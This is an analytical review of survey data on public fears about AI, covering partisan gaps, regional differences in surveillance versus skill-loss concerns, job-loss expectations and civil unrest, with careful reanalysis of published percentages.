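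Two people who both fear surveillance can disagree about who will carry it out. According to YouGov, 50% of Republicans but only 29% of Democrats trusted the US government to use technology responsibly. The figures were 71% and 45% for law enforcement agencies, and 77% and 47% for the military. Democrats had more trust in news organisations (64%, against 36% of Republicans). A Democrat who worries about misinformation in elections might therefore picture fake videos put out by the government, while a Republican who gives the same survey answer might picture newsrooms using AI to slant the news.

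Clearer Thinking's list included AI systems with an ideological bias, whether progressive or conservative. A conservative who thinks chatbots are too progressive and a progressive who fears a chatbot tuned to please the right could both answer "extremely concerned". If both sides answered this way, concern would have zero correlation with politics, even though they fear opposite things.

Answers about the government probably also depend on who runs it. YouGov asked its questions under a Republican president, and Pew's trend is consistent with this explanation. In Pew surveys that began in 2021, mostly under a Democratic president, Republicans were more concerned than Democrats, but the gap had closed by June 2025, five months after a Republican took office. Many other things changed in those years, including how many people use chatbots, so the timing is weak evidence. Asking the same questions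 after the presidency next changes party would be a better test.

The widest party gaps are on military uses of AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 72% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans opposed letting the military use AI to select targets. That 45-point gap is wider than the 37-point gap between Gen Z and the Silent Generation on the same question. 60% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans opposed the military using AI for surveillance for security purposes.

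Clearer Thinking nevertheless found no notable link between politics and concern about autonomous weapons. The two results may differ because Quinnipiac's respondents were presumably thinking of their own country's military, whereas Clearer Thinking described weapons that could belong to anybody. A Republican may fear autonomous weapons and conclude that America needs better ones. If so, Republicans would imagine a disaster caused by a rival's weapons, and Democrats one caused by America's own. But the responses to Annenberg's question about competition with China do not support this idea, because Republicans were, if anything, slightly less likely than Democrats to expect AI to do harm in that area.

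Republican tolerance of surveillance also seems to have limits. In a March 2026 poll published by Demand Progress (2026), an advocacy group, 52% of Republicans disagreed with unrestricted access to the technology for analysing citizens' personal data, and 40% agreed. Among Democrats, 74% disagreed. The group's wording may have raised opposition in both parties, but Republicans appear more wary when asked about citizens' data than when asked about security.

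### What goes on the list

YouGov found much bigger differences on subjects that already divided the parties. Among Democrats, 75% were concerned about technology's effect on the environment, compared with 39% of Republicans. For both economic inequality and discrimination, the figures were 70% and 44%. Republicans were more concerned about moral values, by 75% to 63%. Clearer Thinking's two correlations, on inequality and on bias, fit this pattern. People seem to apply their existing political worries to AI, so these gaps are poor evidence of partisan theories about the technology itself.

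It also means that the choice of items can influence which party looks more afraid. Annenberg's 13 areas include the environment but not moral values, religion or the political slant of chatbots. A list with those items might show Republicans more worried than Democrats on several. Clearer Thinking left out the environmental cost of data centres, which it says became prominent only while the study was under way. Including it might have changed the finding that politics does not predict overall concern.

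Even the environmental gap may change. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to new local data centres rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 57% to 69% among Democrats between spring and summer 2026. Many of those Republicans may care more about electricity bills than about the climate. In Quinnipiac's poll, 72% of all opponents of a local data centre cited electricity costs, and 64% cited water use.

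### Believing in extinction and voting on something else

The Argument, a US magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% said AI was likely to cause extinction. Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, reports that only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

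If 27% of voters think AI is likely to cause extinction and 25% think so without ranking AI as a top issue, only about 2% both expect extinction and rank AI highly. That is about 7% of those who expect extinction, though rounding means it could be anywhere from 4% to 11%. Among other voters, about 4 in 73 rank AI as a top issue, or between 5% and 6%. So voters who expect extinction are hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a priority, and most of the people who do treat it as one must have something other than extinction in mind.

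The published summary does not break these answers down by party. In YouGov's polls on extinction, Democrats showed more concern on one question and Republicans briefly did on another, so neither side currently seems more afraid of extinction than the other.

Part of the reason may be that politicians gain little by taking sides on AI, which 94% of voters don't rank among their top two issues. Jain compares AI to abortion. Polls before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade showed that ending it was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. A sudden wave of lay-offs could likewise change opinion on AI in ways that current polls don't show. Jain thinks nobody knows which party that would help.

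### Geography or ideology?

Outside the United States, the best-known claim about left and right is Social Europe's conclusion that left-wing hostility to AI is "distinctly Anglo-American" and that the divide is geographical, not ideological. It is based on a survey by the pollster Mandate of nearly 14,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and seven continental European countries. In the United States, 50% said that AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 46% in Britain and 35% on the continent. Among progressive voters in the two English-speaking countries, the figure was as high as 57%, while positive and neutral answers dominated among comparable voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain.

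The figures support half of that claim. The English-speaking countries differ from the continent by 11 to 15 points, but the gap between progressives and other voters within those countries could be just as wide. If the 57% for progressives is the American figure and 35% of Americans count as progressive, the other 65% must average (50 − 0.35 × 57) ÷ 0.65, or about 46%, which is 11 points lower. If the 57% is British, the same calculation gives 40% for other Britons, a gap of 17 points.

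The claim about the continental left is also weaker than it sounds. If positive and neutral answers dominate, fewer than half of left-wing voters think AI is harmful, but that share could still be well above the continental average of 35%. Social Europe gives no figures for right-wing voters, so we can't tell how far apart left and right are in Poland or Spain.

Continental Europeans may look calmer about AI than Americans partly because fewer of them have taken a position. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% were neutral about AI's merits or answered "don't know". In a country where 43% have no firm view and 35% call AI harmful, about 61% of the people with a view are negative.

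A separate YouGov survey also found people in English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans, so the difference in mood is probably real. That difference hardly extends to views about extinction. In every country in the survey, between 9% and 16% of people chose robots or AI as one of the three most likely causes of human extinction, while 53% to 65% chose nuclear war. There is little European evidence on whether left and right differ about AI causing extinction, beyond the handful of Reform voters in Britain who named AI unprompted. Asking left- and right-wing voters in several countries to describe the disaster they expect, and who would cause it, would reveal far more than another comparison of how negative they feel.

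## Where do people fear surveillance, and where do they fear loss of skill and meaning?

In interviews that an AI conducted with Claude users in December 2025, 17% of Western Europeans raised surveillance and privacy when asked what could go wrong, compared with 7% of East Asians, who talked more about losing skill and meaning. The two groups were about equally negative about AI and about equally worried about jobs, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the main report on the interviews. A survey from China seems to contradict these findings, because students at the country's two leading universities ranked surveillance as the most worrying risk of AI.

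### Hopes first, then fears

Anthropic tested its AI interviewer on 1,250 professionals before using it on a large scale. In the main study, the interviewer asked a fixed set of questions and wrote its own follow-ups. It first asked people what AI would do for them if they could "wave a magic wand", and then whether AI had ever taken a step towards that. It asked last whether AI could develop in ways that went against their vision or values.

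People described their fears just after describing their hopes, and often as the opposite of them. Someone who has just wished for a patient tutor may be more likely to worry about pupils who stop thinking for themselves than someone who has just wished for a cure for cancer.

Claude then sorted the answers, giving each person's hope a single category but allowing several for their fears. Surveillance and privacy came up in 13.1% of interviews and loss of meaning or creativity in 11.7%, while about 11% of people had no concerns.

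The surveillance code covered authoritarian control and milder concerns such as profiling by advertisers. For example, one office worker in the Netherlands feared a world of advertising and spying in which "everything around me becomes smart in a way that slightly works against me".

Fears about losing skill were often just as personal. A South Korean who got excellent grades with AI's help admitted, "I just memorized what AI gave me." Of the people who worried about cognitive atrophy, 46% had seen it firsthand. Teachers were the most likely to have seen it (24%), followed by academics (19%) and students (16%), while only 4% of tradespeople had. Few of the published remarks are about what would happen to a society if everyone's thinking declined.

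The codes also overlap. A student in Japan felt that Claude was drawing the line between its thinking and the student's own, and added that "even what I just said doesn't feel like my own opinion". Anthropic published these remarks as an example of concern about human autonomy, but they would fit cognitive atrophy just as well.

### Half the surveillance, slightly more atrophy

Western Europe and East Asia had nearly the same rates of "negative" feeling about AI (35.6% and 34.5%) and of concern about jobs and the economy (22.5% and 21.9%). The "negative" rates probably include neutral interviews. Claude rated each interview's overall feeling about AI from 1 to 7, and the 67% that scored 5 or more counted as positive. The average "negative" rate on the regional chart is 33%, which is exactly the remainder.

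About 15,000 of the people interviewed were in Western Europe and 10,000 in East Asia, so the margin of error for the ten-point gap on surveillance is less than one point. In Anthropic's summary, the West worries about who owns and controls AI, while East Asia worries about what using it does to people.

Comparing East Asia with everyone else supports the first half of that summary much more strongly than the second. The figures below for everyone else are the total minus the East Asian answers.

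| Share raising each concern | East Asia | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and privacy | 7% | about 14% |
| Laws and oversight | 12% | about 15% |
| Jobs and the economy | 22% | about 22% |
| Cognitive atrophy | 18% | about 16% |
| Loss of meaning or creativity | 13% | about 12% |

East Asians raised surveillance half as often as other people did, but they raised cognitive atrophy and loss of meaning only slightly more often. The region is therefore unusual mainly for how seldom people raised surveillance. A general lack of concern wouldn't explain this, because it would have lowered all the figures. In sub-Saharan Africa, by contrast, most concerns were less common, and 18% of people had none, about double the rate in North America.

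The small difference on cognitive atrophy could easily come from something other than culture. East Asians were the most likely to want AI to help them change as people (19%, against 14% overall). If people with this hope are twice as likely as others to mention atrophy, their larger share in East Asia would raise the region's figure by about 0.8 points, nearly half of the 1.7 points by which it exceeds the overall rate. Anthropic acknowledges that asking about hopes first may have encouraged people to dwell on tensions between their hopes and fears, but argues that this can't be the whole explanation because some hopes and fears went together much more often than others.

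The mix of occupations could matter as much. Students were about twice as likely as the average person to have seen cognitive atrophy firsthand. If the share of students were 20 percentage points higher in the East Asian sample than in the others, that alone would add about 1.6 points.

The gap on surveillance is much harder to explain away. The model could have miscoded some answers; for example, it might have filed a Japanese speaker's fear of a *kanri shakai*, or "managed society", under autonomy. But if East Asians raised surveillance as often as Western Europeans did, the model must have missed ten of every 17 of their mentions.

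People who fear surveillance may also have refused the interview. Anthropic told people beforehand that it would use their answers for research and might publish them with identifying details removed, which gave anyone who distrusts technology companies with their data a good reason to decline. Such refusals would lower the figure for surveillance everywhere, and they would exaggerate the gap if they were more common in Seoul than in Berlin. The people who took part were also unusually positive about AI, with at least 60% viewing it positively in every country.

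### East Asia without China

Almost none of the East Asians can have been in mainland China. Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* lists Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Mongolia, but not mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), published three months before the interviews, names China as a place where Anthropic's terms forbid the use of its services. Anthropic reports that Japan and South Korea are among the five countries that use Claude most, so most of the 10,000 East Asians were probably Japanese or Korean.

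A few people in mainland China may have taken part anyway. US chatbots are officially off limits there, but people can get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. These users can't have changed the results much. Even if 500 of the 10,000 were in mainland China and none of them dared to mention surveillance, the rate among the others would be 7.4% instead of 7%.

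The interviews and the Chinese student survey don't contradict each other, because the interviews are about Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, not China. Those three are democracies, so the 7% isn't evidence that people under an authoritarian government don't mind being watched.

### What the Chinese students ranked

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, report answers from 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University. They collected the responses over a few days in April 2024 through each university's "Treehole", an online forum open only to current students. About 60% of respondents were men, which the researchers think is close to the proportion at the two universities.

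Among the students, 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and only 31% said they worried about its effects on their daily lives. When they ranked a list of AI risks, 26.6% put surveillance or loss of privacy first, more than chose any other risk. It also ranked highest when Corvino and Li combined all the rankings.

The seven items on the reported list were surveillance, existential risk, misinformation, wealth inequality, political tension, bias and the welfare of AI systems. If students had chosen at random, each item would have received about 14% of first places, and surveillance received nearly twice that. But students could not choose job loss or loss of skill, which were both among the four most common concerns in Anthropic's interviews, because neither was on the list.

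A high rank is also weak evidence of fear. Existential risk received the second-most first places on the same list, yet only 17% of the students agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 64% disagreed. They also ranked AI last among likely causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Some of them evidently ranked existential risk high because it would be terrible, without expecting it to happen. Surveillance, by contrast, was clearly possible, since many Chinese cities already have cameras that recognise faces.

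Self-censorship probably doesn't explain why surveillance ranked first. Corvino and Li warn that people in authoritarian systems may give the answers they think the state wants. The students answered anonymously, but they gave their WeChat IDs so the researchers could pay them 3 to 20 yuan. A student made nervous by this would presumably rank surveillance lower. But the item also mentioned loss of privacy, so a student could choose it while thinking of shopping apps rather than the police.

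The list itself is a better explanation. Privacy also came at or near the top of the lists shown to Americans in the Annenberg surveys, to British adults and to AI researchers.

People mention privacy much less often when there is no list to remind them of it. In the free-text answers that Moreira and colleagues collected from 330 Americans, loss of personal privacy appeared 17 times, a decline in inventive thinking 42 times, and overreliance on AI 20 times. These Americans therefore wrote about losing skill more than about losing privacy, the same order Anthropic found in East Asia. The gap between Chinese students and East Asian users of Claude looks a lot like the gap between Americans' answers with and without a list.

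### Cameras on the road

Another study, *AI Eyes on the Road* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), does suggest that Chinese people mind AI surveillance less than Westerners do. The researchers asked people in China, Europe and the United States about three kinds of traffic surveillance. In the first, human operators watch footage from ordinary cameras. In the second, AI analyses the footage to pick out accidents, offences and the people involved. The third also publicly shames people who break the rules by showing their faces, names and ID details on a roadside screen, as some Chinese cities have done with jaywalkers.

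Everyone saw pictures and short descriptions of all three, in varying order, and rated each on a seven-point scale. After the researchers removed incomplete and rushed answers, 601 participants remained, about 200 from each region. The averages below are adjusted for age and gender.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance: ordinary cameras | 4.99 | 4.93 | 4.86 |
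| Acceptance: AI | 5.04 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| Acceptance: AI with public shaming | 4.77 | 3.01 | 3.18 |
| Risk: ordinary cameras | 4.21 | 4.12 | 4.12 |
| Risk: AI | 4.27 | 4.88 | 4.98 |
| Risk: AI with public shaming | 4.46 | 5.44 | 5.37 |

Participants in China, Europe and the United States accepted ordinary cameras almost equally, so the Chinese participants probably weren't just giving higher marks to everything or more relaxed about cameras in general. With AI surveillance, acceptance fell by about one point in Europe and the United States but not in China. The shaming screens were the least popular option in every region, although the drop in China was small.

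Fear of surveillance may not be the whole reason for the Western drop. Europeans and Americans also thought AI would make the cameras worse at keeping roads safe, while Chinese participants saw no difference. A driver in Lyon, for example, might reject the system because she expects it to fine the wrong car. Chinese participants accepted the AI cameras but still saw some risk in all three systems, with averages slightly above the midpoint.

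The samples are weak. The researchers recruited people through online platforms and by asking participants to share the survey, and offered it only in English and Chinese. They assigned people to the region where they had lived longest in the past ten years, so a participant counted as Chinese could have been a graduate student living in Gothenburg. They didn't ask about education, so the study can't show whether Chinese graduates accept surveillance less than other Chinese people do.

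### Public streets and private lives

The Chinese students and the Chinese road users were asked about different things. Traffic cameras record people in public for a purpose most of them support, whereas "surveillance or loss of privacy" could include a system that reads their messages. The same person can welcome traffic cameras and still dread having their messages read.

*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a small study that covered both public behaviour and private life, compared 60 people from China with 52 from Germany. Participants read short statements about what AI might do in the next ten years and rated each for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The researchers converted these ratings to scales from −100% to +100%.

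The Chinese participants thought it very likely that AI would supervise public behaviour (64.1%), one of their highest ratings for likelihood. They rated AI supervision of private life as one of the greatest risks (40.0%). They also saw less benefit in it than in any other item, including the destruction of humanity (−37.0% compared with −28.6%). Germans rated the supervision of private life as riskier, at 72.7%.

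This fits the idea that educated Chinese people object to AI in their private lives more than to AI in the street, but the evidence is very thin. Each person rated only 15 of the 71 statements, so about 13 Chinese and 11 German participants rated each one. If their answers varied as much as answers did across the study, the margin of error for a difference between the countries is almost 50 points, which is larger than the 33-point gap on private life. Some results also look odd. The Germans rated the risk of AI increasing social justice at 83.3%, higher than the risk of AI supervising their private lives. They may have been wary of a machine that decides what is just, or the figure may be due to chance in who saw that statement.

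The averages across all 71 statements are more reliable. The Germans saw more risk in AI than the Chinese did (18.4% against 3.5%) and valued it less overall (−11.9% against 19.7%). The Germans' verdict on a statement depended about twice as much on its benefits as on its risks, while the Chinese participants weighed the two about equally, so the Germans' lower valuation wasn't due to giving risk more weight.

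*Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (2026), a region-by-region summary, describes China as less concerned about individual privacy and says that fear of state surveillance is rising in the Middle East. The evidence on China is more mixed. It supports greater acceptance of AI on public roads, but educated Chinese people in two samples put intrusion into private life at or near the top of their worries. It is unknown whether less educated Chinese people feel the same. Corvino and Li point out that there is little data on how citizens living under these systems see them.

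### Seoul in 2019

An older study helps explain why so few East Asians brought up surveillance in the interviews. In *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2020) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. They asked what feelings or emotions came to mind when people heard the phrase "Artificial Intelligence". Professional coders sorted the answers, in the original languages, into 92 codes, which the researchers then combined into the four groups in the title.

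Only 14% of South Koreans gave answers classed as "worrying", compared with 31% of people in France and 30% in the United States. South Koreans were the most likely to call AI useful or futuristic, and the least likely to sound excited. The "worrying" category combined surveillance, job loss, loss of skill and AI taking over, so the percentages don't show which of these concerns South Koreans raised less often.

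The same people also answered a closed question about privacy. In every country except India, between 50% and 64% expected AI to reduce their privacy. South Korea was in the same range as France and the United States, though South Koreans had been less than half as likely to express worry in their own words. If the same is true today, many of the Koreans who didn't mention surveillance to Claude would still have agreed that AI reduces privacy, but either it wasn't the first thing they thought of or they didn't think it terrible.

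People also meant very different things by privacy. One American suspected that their phone was listening to conversations. A Nigerian mentioned an app that undresses people in photographs, and someone in India complained that a machine had announced their weight and height in public. Only the first example involves being watched by a company, and none involves a surveillance state.

The claim that East Asians worry about AI's effect on their own lives has better support in Kelley and colleagues' survey than in the interviews. In the survey, 61% of South Koreans expected AI to weaken personal relationships, compared with 34% to 50% in the other countries. One Korean wrote that AI "makes life convenient and can replace humans". The gap of at least 11 points is far larger than the two-point gap between East Asia and everyone else on cognitive atrophy, but it concerns relationships, not skill,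 and comes from an online panel in one East Asian country.

The fear of cognitive atrophy also extends beyond East Asia. More than half of the Americans in the large survey that Anthropic commissioned chose it from a list.

### Longer conversations

Two other projects have used discussion to study these questions in several countries. *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues, 2025) brought members of the public together in Nigeria, Japan and Germany in 2024, in sessions of three and a half or six hours. Participants imagined a desirable future with generative AI, worked out what might follow from using it, and assessed the risks. These discussions come much closer than a survey to recording a whole pathway. But each group discussed only one subject, which was either education, public services, or arts and culture. A group discussing schools will naturally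 talk about pupils who stop learning, and one discussing public services will talk about what the state knows about people, so comparing Japan with Germany is fair only if the groups had the same subject.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies public input into AI, runs the Global Dialogues, in which people answer questions online and explain their reasons. The project's *How the World Lives with AI* covers seven rounds in 2025, with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Each round had only about 1,000 people, according to the project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*. If a round were spread evenly over 70 countries, each country would have about 14 people and a margin of error of about 26 points. The results can describe the whole sample, but the national samples are too small to compare countries such as Japan and France.

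Across the whole sample, 87% feared that children would become emotionally dependent on AI, and 73% wanted to actively discourage such attachment, although 81% considered AI a valuable educational tool. Adults were more relaxed about their own use, with 67% using AI for emotional support at least once a month.

They were also more likely to trust AI chatbots (55%) than AI companies (about 34%), and 58% trusted chatbots more than their elected representatives. This makes it harder to treat surveillance and dependence as rival fears. A man who tells a chatbot what he would never tell his wife is coming to rely on it, and he is also giving a company he may not trust a record of his private life. If an interviewer asked him what could go wrong, he might mention either one, depending on which he thought of first.

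## Where is mass job loss the main fear?

Australians and South Koreans are the most likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in their country, but Filipinos are the most worried about being replaced themselves. People can also fear for social order if too many people lose their work. This fear comes closest to a pathway to catastrophe, but pollsters seldom ask about it.

One person can fear some effects of AI much more than others. While testing a survey question, Gallup interviewed a South African who proudly called ChatGPT the 15th employee in his company. He was uneasy about job displacement there in South Africa, and he also feared that AI would kill people because "it knows our weaknesses". He apparently wasn't worried about his own job, so his answer to a question about that alone would have suggested that AI didn't worry him.

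### Fewer jobs in the country

More people expected AI to reduce jobs than to increase them in 34 of the 37 countries in a Pew survey that Lippert and colleagues reported in September 2026. TechSpot reports that a median of 46% expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, 9% more and 13% little difference, while 25% weren't sure. The share expecting fewer jobs was highest in Australia and South Korea (76% each), just ahead of the United States. АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary, also lists Greece (68%), Canada and Britain (61% each) and France (60%).

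YouGov asked a similar question in nine Western countries in August 2025. In most of them, a majority expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. The share ranged from 45% to 66%, with Britain and Australia highest. Only 6% to 14% expected AI to create more jobs, and 11% to 23% expected gains and losses to balance.

People in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States tended to be gloomier about jobs than people in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. They were also gloomier about AI in general. In the English-speaking countries, 31% to 36% thought its drawbacks would outweigh its benefits, compared with 14% to 27% in the other five.

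Language looks less important in Pew's figures. Greeks were more likely than Canadians or Britons to expect fewer jobs, the French were only one point behind, and South Koreans tied with Australians.

People in a country can expect job losses without fearing them most. YouGov also asked what effect AI had already had on 17 areas of life, and job security got the worst average score. In Britain its net score, the share who saw a positive effect minus the share who saw a negative one, was −56. But the score was +6 in Italy and +10 in Spain, while AI's effects on the news media and on national democracy had negative net scores in every country, so Italians and Spaniards didn't see jobs as the area AI had harmed most. The most common forecast in both countries was still that AI would destroy more jobs than it creates, so some people there probably expect the harm to come later.

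### Richer and poorer countries

In Pew's survey, people in poorer countries were less likely to expect job losses. In Nigeria, 26% expected fewer jobs and 27% expected more, while many people in Thailand and the Philippines weren't sure. TechSpot suggests that people in rich countries are more pessimistic because they expect AI to take mostly white-collar jobs. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* also describes fears about white-collar and entry-level jobs as especially strong in advanced economies.

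Part of the gap comes from people who are unsure. In many middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people were more likely to expect fewer jobs, largely because poorer and less educated people were more often unsure. But this doesn't explain Nigeria, where 49% of those who expected the number of jobs to change expected it to fall, compared with about 84% when calculated from the 37-country medians. Medians allow only a rough comparison.

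A survey that reaches fewer people who are unsure can produce a different ranking. Sinar Daily's *73 per cent of Malaysians fear job losses due to AI* reports an Ipsos poll of 33 countries in which 65% of people expected AI to cause significant job losses. The share was 73% in Malaysia and highest in Indonesia, at 85%. Ipsos conducts such polls mainly online, and in poorer countries online samples are more educated and urban than the population. In Pew's results, educated, urban people are the most likely to expect job losses.

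Another set of figures is too doubtful to use. Stanford HAI reports that in 2025 more than 60% of people in Nigeria, Japan, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and India expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. That is hard to reconcile with the 76% of South Koreans who told Pew a year later that they expected fewer jobs. The chart printed with the claim shows answers to a different question, whether advancing science or protecting industries through regulation should come first. The same passage reports that 67% of Americans and 68% of Canadians expected AI to eliminate jobs, so those figures also need checking against the original data.

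### Losing one's own job

Between October 2025 and January 2026, Gallup International, an association of pollsters unconnected with the American company Gallup, asked 60,458 adults in 61 countries whether they worried that AI could replace their own job. According to The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions*, 36% were worried, 46% were not, and 14% were outside the workforce.

People in poorer countries were more worried this time. The net score, which is the share who were worried minus the share who weren't, was +7 for low-income countries, 0 for middle-income countries and −20 for high-income ones. The Philippines had the highest score (+61), followed by India (+40) and Indonesia (+36). Estonia (−45), Sweden (−44) and Norway (−43) had the lowest. The Star's *South-East Asians are very worried about AI* (2026) gives Malaysia's score as +9, Thailand's as +2, Australia's as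 −21 and Japan's as −23.

Australia ties for first place on Pew's question about the country's jobs, but far more Australians are calm than worried about their own job. In the Philippines, many people have no firm view about the country's jobs, but most are worried about their own. Losing a job is probably more frightening where few people have savings or unemployment benefits, whatever they think of AI. The Philippines also has a large call-centre industry, which chatbots threaten directly. See Toh Wai Yu, whose company supplied the Malaysian data, says that anxiety in Malaysia reflects doubts about whether workers can move into new roles quickly enough, not resistance to the technology.

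Pakistani workers seem more worried than the average worker, although Pakistan looks like an exception because only 13% of people there said they were worried. That 13% is a share of all adults, including the 52% who did no paid work and the 26% who gave no answer. Another 10% weren't worried, so about 57% of those who had paid work and gave a view were worried. Across all 61 countries, 36% were worried and 46% weren't, which gives about 44% by the same calculation. The 57% must be based on only about 230 Pakistanis, so its margin of error is about 6 points, but the gap between the two figures is larger than that.

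The question may also pick up fears about finding work. In Ukraine, one of the calmer European countries, Babel's *30% of Ukrainians fear that artificial intelligence will be able to replace* reports that temporarily unemployed people were the most worried group, at 40%, while 78% of self-employed people weren't worried. The unemployed had no current job to lose, so they were presumably thinking of the jobs they hoped to get.

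In YouGov's nine countries, only 16% to 27% of people in work were worried about AI's effect on their current job, and the English-speaking countries were spread throughout the ranking. They again differed from Western Europe on future careers, which worried 33% to 36% of people in the English-speaking countries and 21% to 28% in the others. Among people aged 18 to 29, the range was 40% to 49% in the English-speaking countries and 23% to 38% in the others. People in English-speaking countries thus seem more pessimistic about where the job market is heading, but not about their current jobs.

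Americans are more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs nationally than to worry about losing their own. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports that 27% of US workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. By comparison, 71% of American adults expected AI to reduce jobs in the country. The two views are compatible because a country can lose millions of jobs while most workers keep theirs.

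South Koreans, by contrast, are pessimistic about both, if thinking that job loss is possible counts as pessimism. S&P Global (2026) found that two-thirds of the internet users it surveyed in South Korea and India felt that AI could replace them. Someone can think this is possible without worrying about it, so the figure isn't comparable with Gallup International's. Fewer people also agree when asked whether replacement is likely. In the 2025 Ipsos survey that Stanford HAI cites, 11% of people across 30 countries thought AI was very likely to replace their job within five years, about a quarter thought it somewhat likely, and 56% thought it unlikely.

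In Anthropic's interviews with Claude users, 24.6% of those in North America and 18.2% of those in sub-Saharan Africa raised concerns about jobs and the economy, a category that combined personal and national fears. That order matches Pew's results on national jobs, not Gallup International's on personal ones. Excluding people with no concerns, who were more common in Africa, raises the rates to about 27% and 22% and narrows the gap from six points to about five. Claude users may also be among the Africans who gain most from AI, which would give them less reason than their neighbours to fear for their work.

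### From lost jobs to civil unrest

The most detailed evidence on what people expect to follow from mass job loss comes from Britain. For King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), the polling company Opinium surveyed 2,000 members of the public, including 1,215 workers, in April 2026. It also surveyed 1,002 people aged 16 to 29, 1,000 university students and 506 senior decision-makers at businesses with more than ten employees.

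| Share who say that | Public | Workers | Aged 16–29 | Students | Employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They worry about the economic impact of AI job losses | 69% | 69% | 69% | 68% | 63% |
| AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates, causing widespread unemployment | 57% | 54% | 56% | 55% | 37% |
| Companies will invest the savings in more AI, causing further job losses | 59% | 58% | 50% | 54% | 51% |
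| Widespread job losses would be worse than a normal recession | 50% | 50% | 50% | 56% | 39% |
| AI will eliminate jobs so fast that it causes civil unrest | 22% | 23% | 28% | 34% | 10% |

When Pew and YouGov asked about job losses in milder terms, 61% and 66% of Britons expected them. Those figures are not far above the 57% who expected widespread unemployment, so most Britons who expect AI to reduce jobs seem to expect it to eliminate a great many.

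The answers also describe how job losses could lead to more job losses. A company replaces some of its staff with AI and spends the savings on more AI, which then replaces others. Dismissed workers retrain, but in the option for "worse than a normal recession", AI would keep improving and taking more jobs before they could recover. Employers eventually start hiring again in an ordinary recession, but in this scenario they would have no reason to.

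Most of the public (65%) also thought that the economic benefits of AI would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7% thought that society would share them fairly. About half (51%) agreed that AI would increase income inequality and make society more polarised. Someone who believes all this could understandably expect riots.

The published percentages don't show how many people believe the whole chain from unemployment to unrest. The recession question was about what would happen if AI caused widespread job losses, so people who don't expect such losses could answer it too. Since 57% expected widespread unemployment and 50% expected something worse than a recession if AI caused such losses, between 7% and 50% of the public could hold both views. At most 22% can believe the whole chain.

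The question about unrest is more useful for comparing groups because it separated people who expected AI to eliminate jobs fast enough to cause unrest from those who expected slower losses. Among the public, 22% expected the faster losses and 31% the slower ones, so about 42% of those who expected AI to eliminate jobs also expected unrest. That share was also about 42% among workers, 45% among people aged 16 to 29 and 51% among students, but only 19% among employers.

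Employers were about as likely as the public to say on this question that AI would eliminate jobs (54% against 53%), but the two groups expected different consequences. Employers may picture a firm that stops replacing people who retire, while students may picture a year in which nobody hires graduates. Employers were more relaxed about their own firms than about society. Only 23% expected AI to be mainly replacing workers at their firm in five years' time, while 60% expected it to increase inequality and polarisation, a higher share than among the public.

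Students were the most likely to expect unrest, but 33% thought AI would create at least as many jobs as it eliminates, about twice the share of the public (17%). Only 10% of students answered "don't know" to the question about unrest, compared with 31% of the public, which explains some of the students' lead in the raw figures.

The question tied unrest to the speed of job loss, so none of its answers suited someone who expects a town to lose its jobs slowly, over 30 years, and then fall into unrest. That person would probably have chosen "not fast enough to cause civil unrest", so the 22% may leave out some people who expect job loss to end in unrest.

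Of the workers, 38% were worried that AI would replace them and 69% were worried about the economic impact of job losses, so at least 31% were worried about the economy but not about their own job. Graduates were more likely than other workers to worry about being replaced (45% against 34%), but worry about the wider economy didn't vary by education.

This is the opposite of the worldwide pattern in Gallup International's survey, where people with less education were more worried. It also differs from the Exeter surveys, which found no clear difference between graduates and others in Britain. British graduates may have reason to worry if the public is right about which workers are most at risk. When asked, 38% chose junior staff in professional roles and 10% chose low-paid service workers such as cleaners and carers. Graduates were also more excited than other workers about AI making their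 job easier or more interesting (41% against 28%).

There is no comparable international survey data on unrest. The closest is Pew's question about whether AI will widen or narrow the gap between rich and poor. In all 37 countries, more people expected it to widen the gap than to narrow it, according to АПН. The share expecting a wider gap was highest in South Korea (54%), followed by Australia (52%), the United States (46%), Greece (42%) and Canada (41%), much the same order as for job losses. Pakistanis were the most hopeful, with 24% expecting AI to narrow the gap. But a country can become more unequal for decades without riots, so these answers don't show whether South Koreans expect anything worse than fewer jobs and richer owners.

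## Where do people imagine AI escaping human control or ending humanity?

People in many countries say they fear that AI will take control, but it is hard to tell where this fear is most common. Polls that cover many countries mostly measure optimism, and most polls on loss of control or extinction cover a single country.

### "Takes control" in 15 countries

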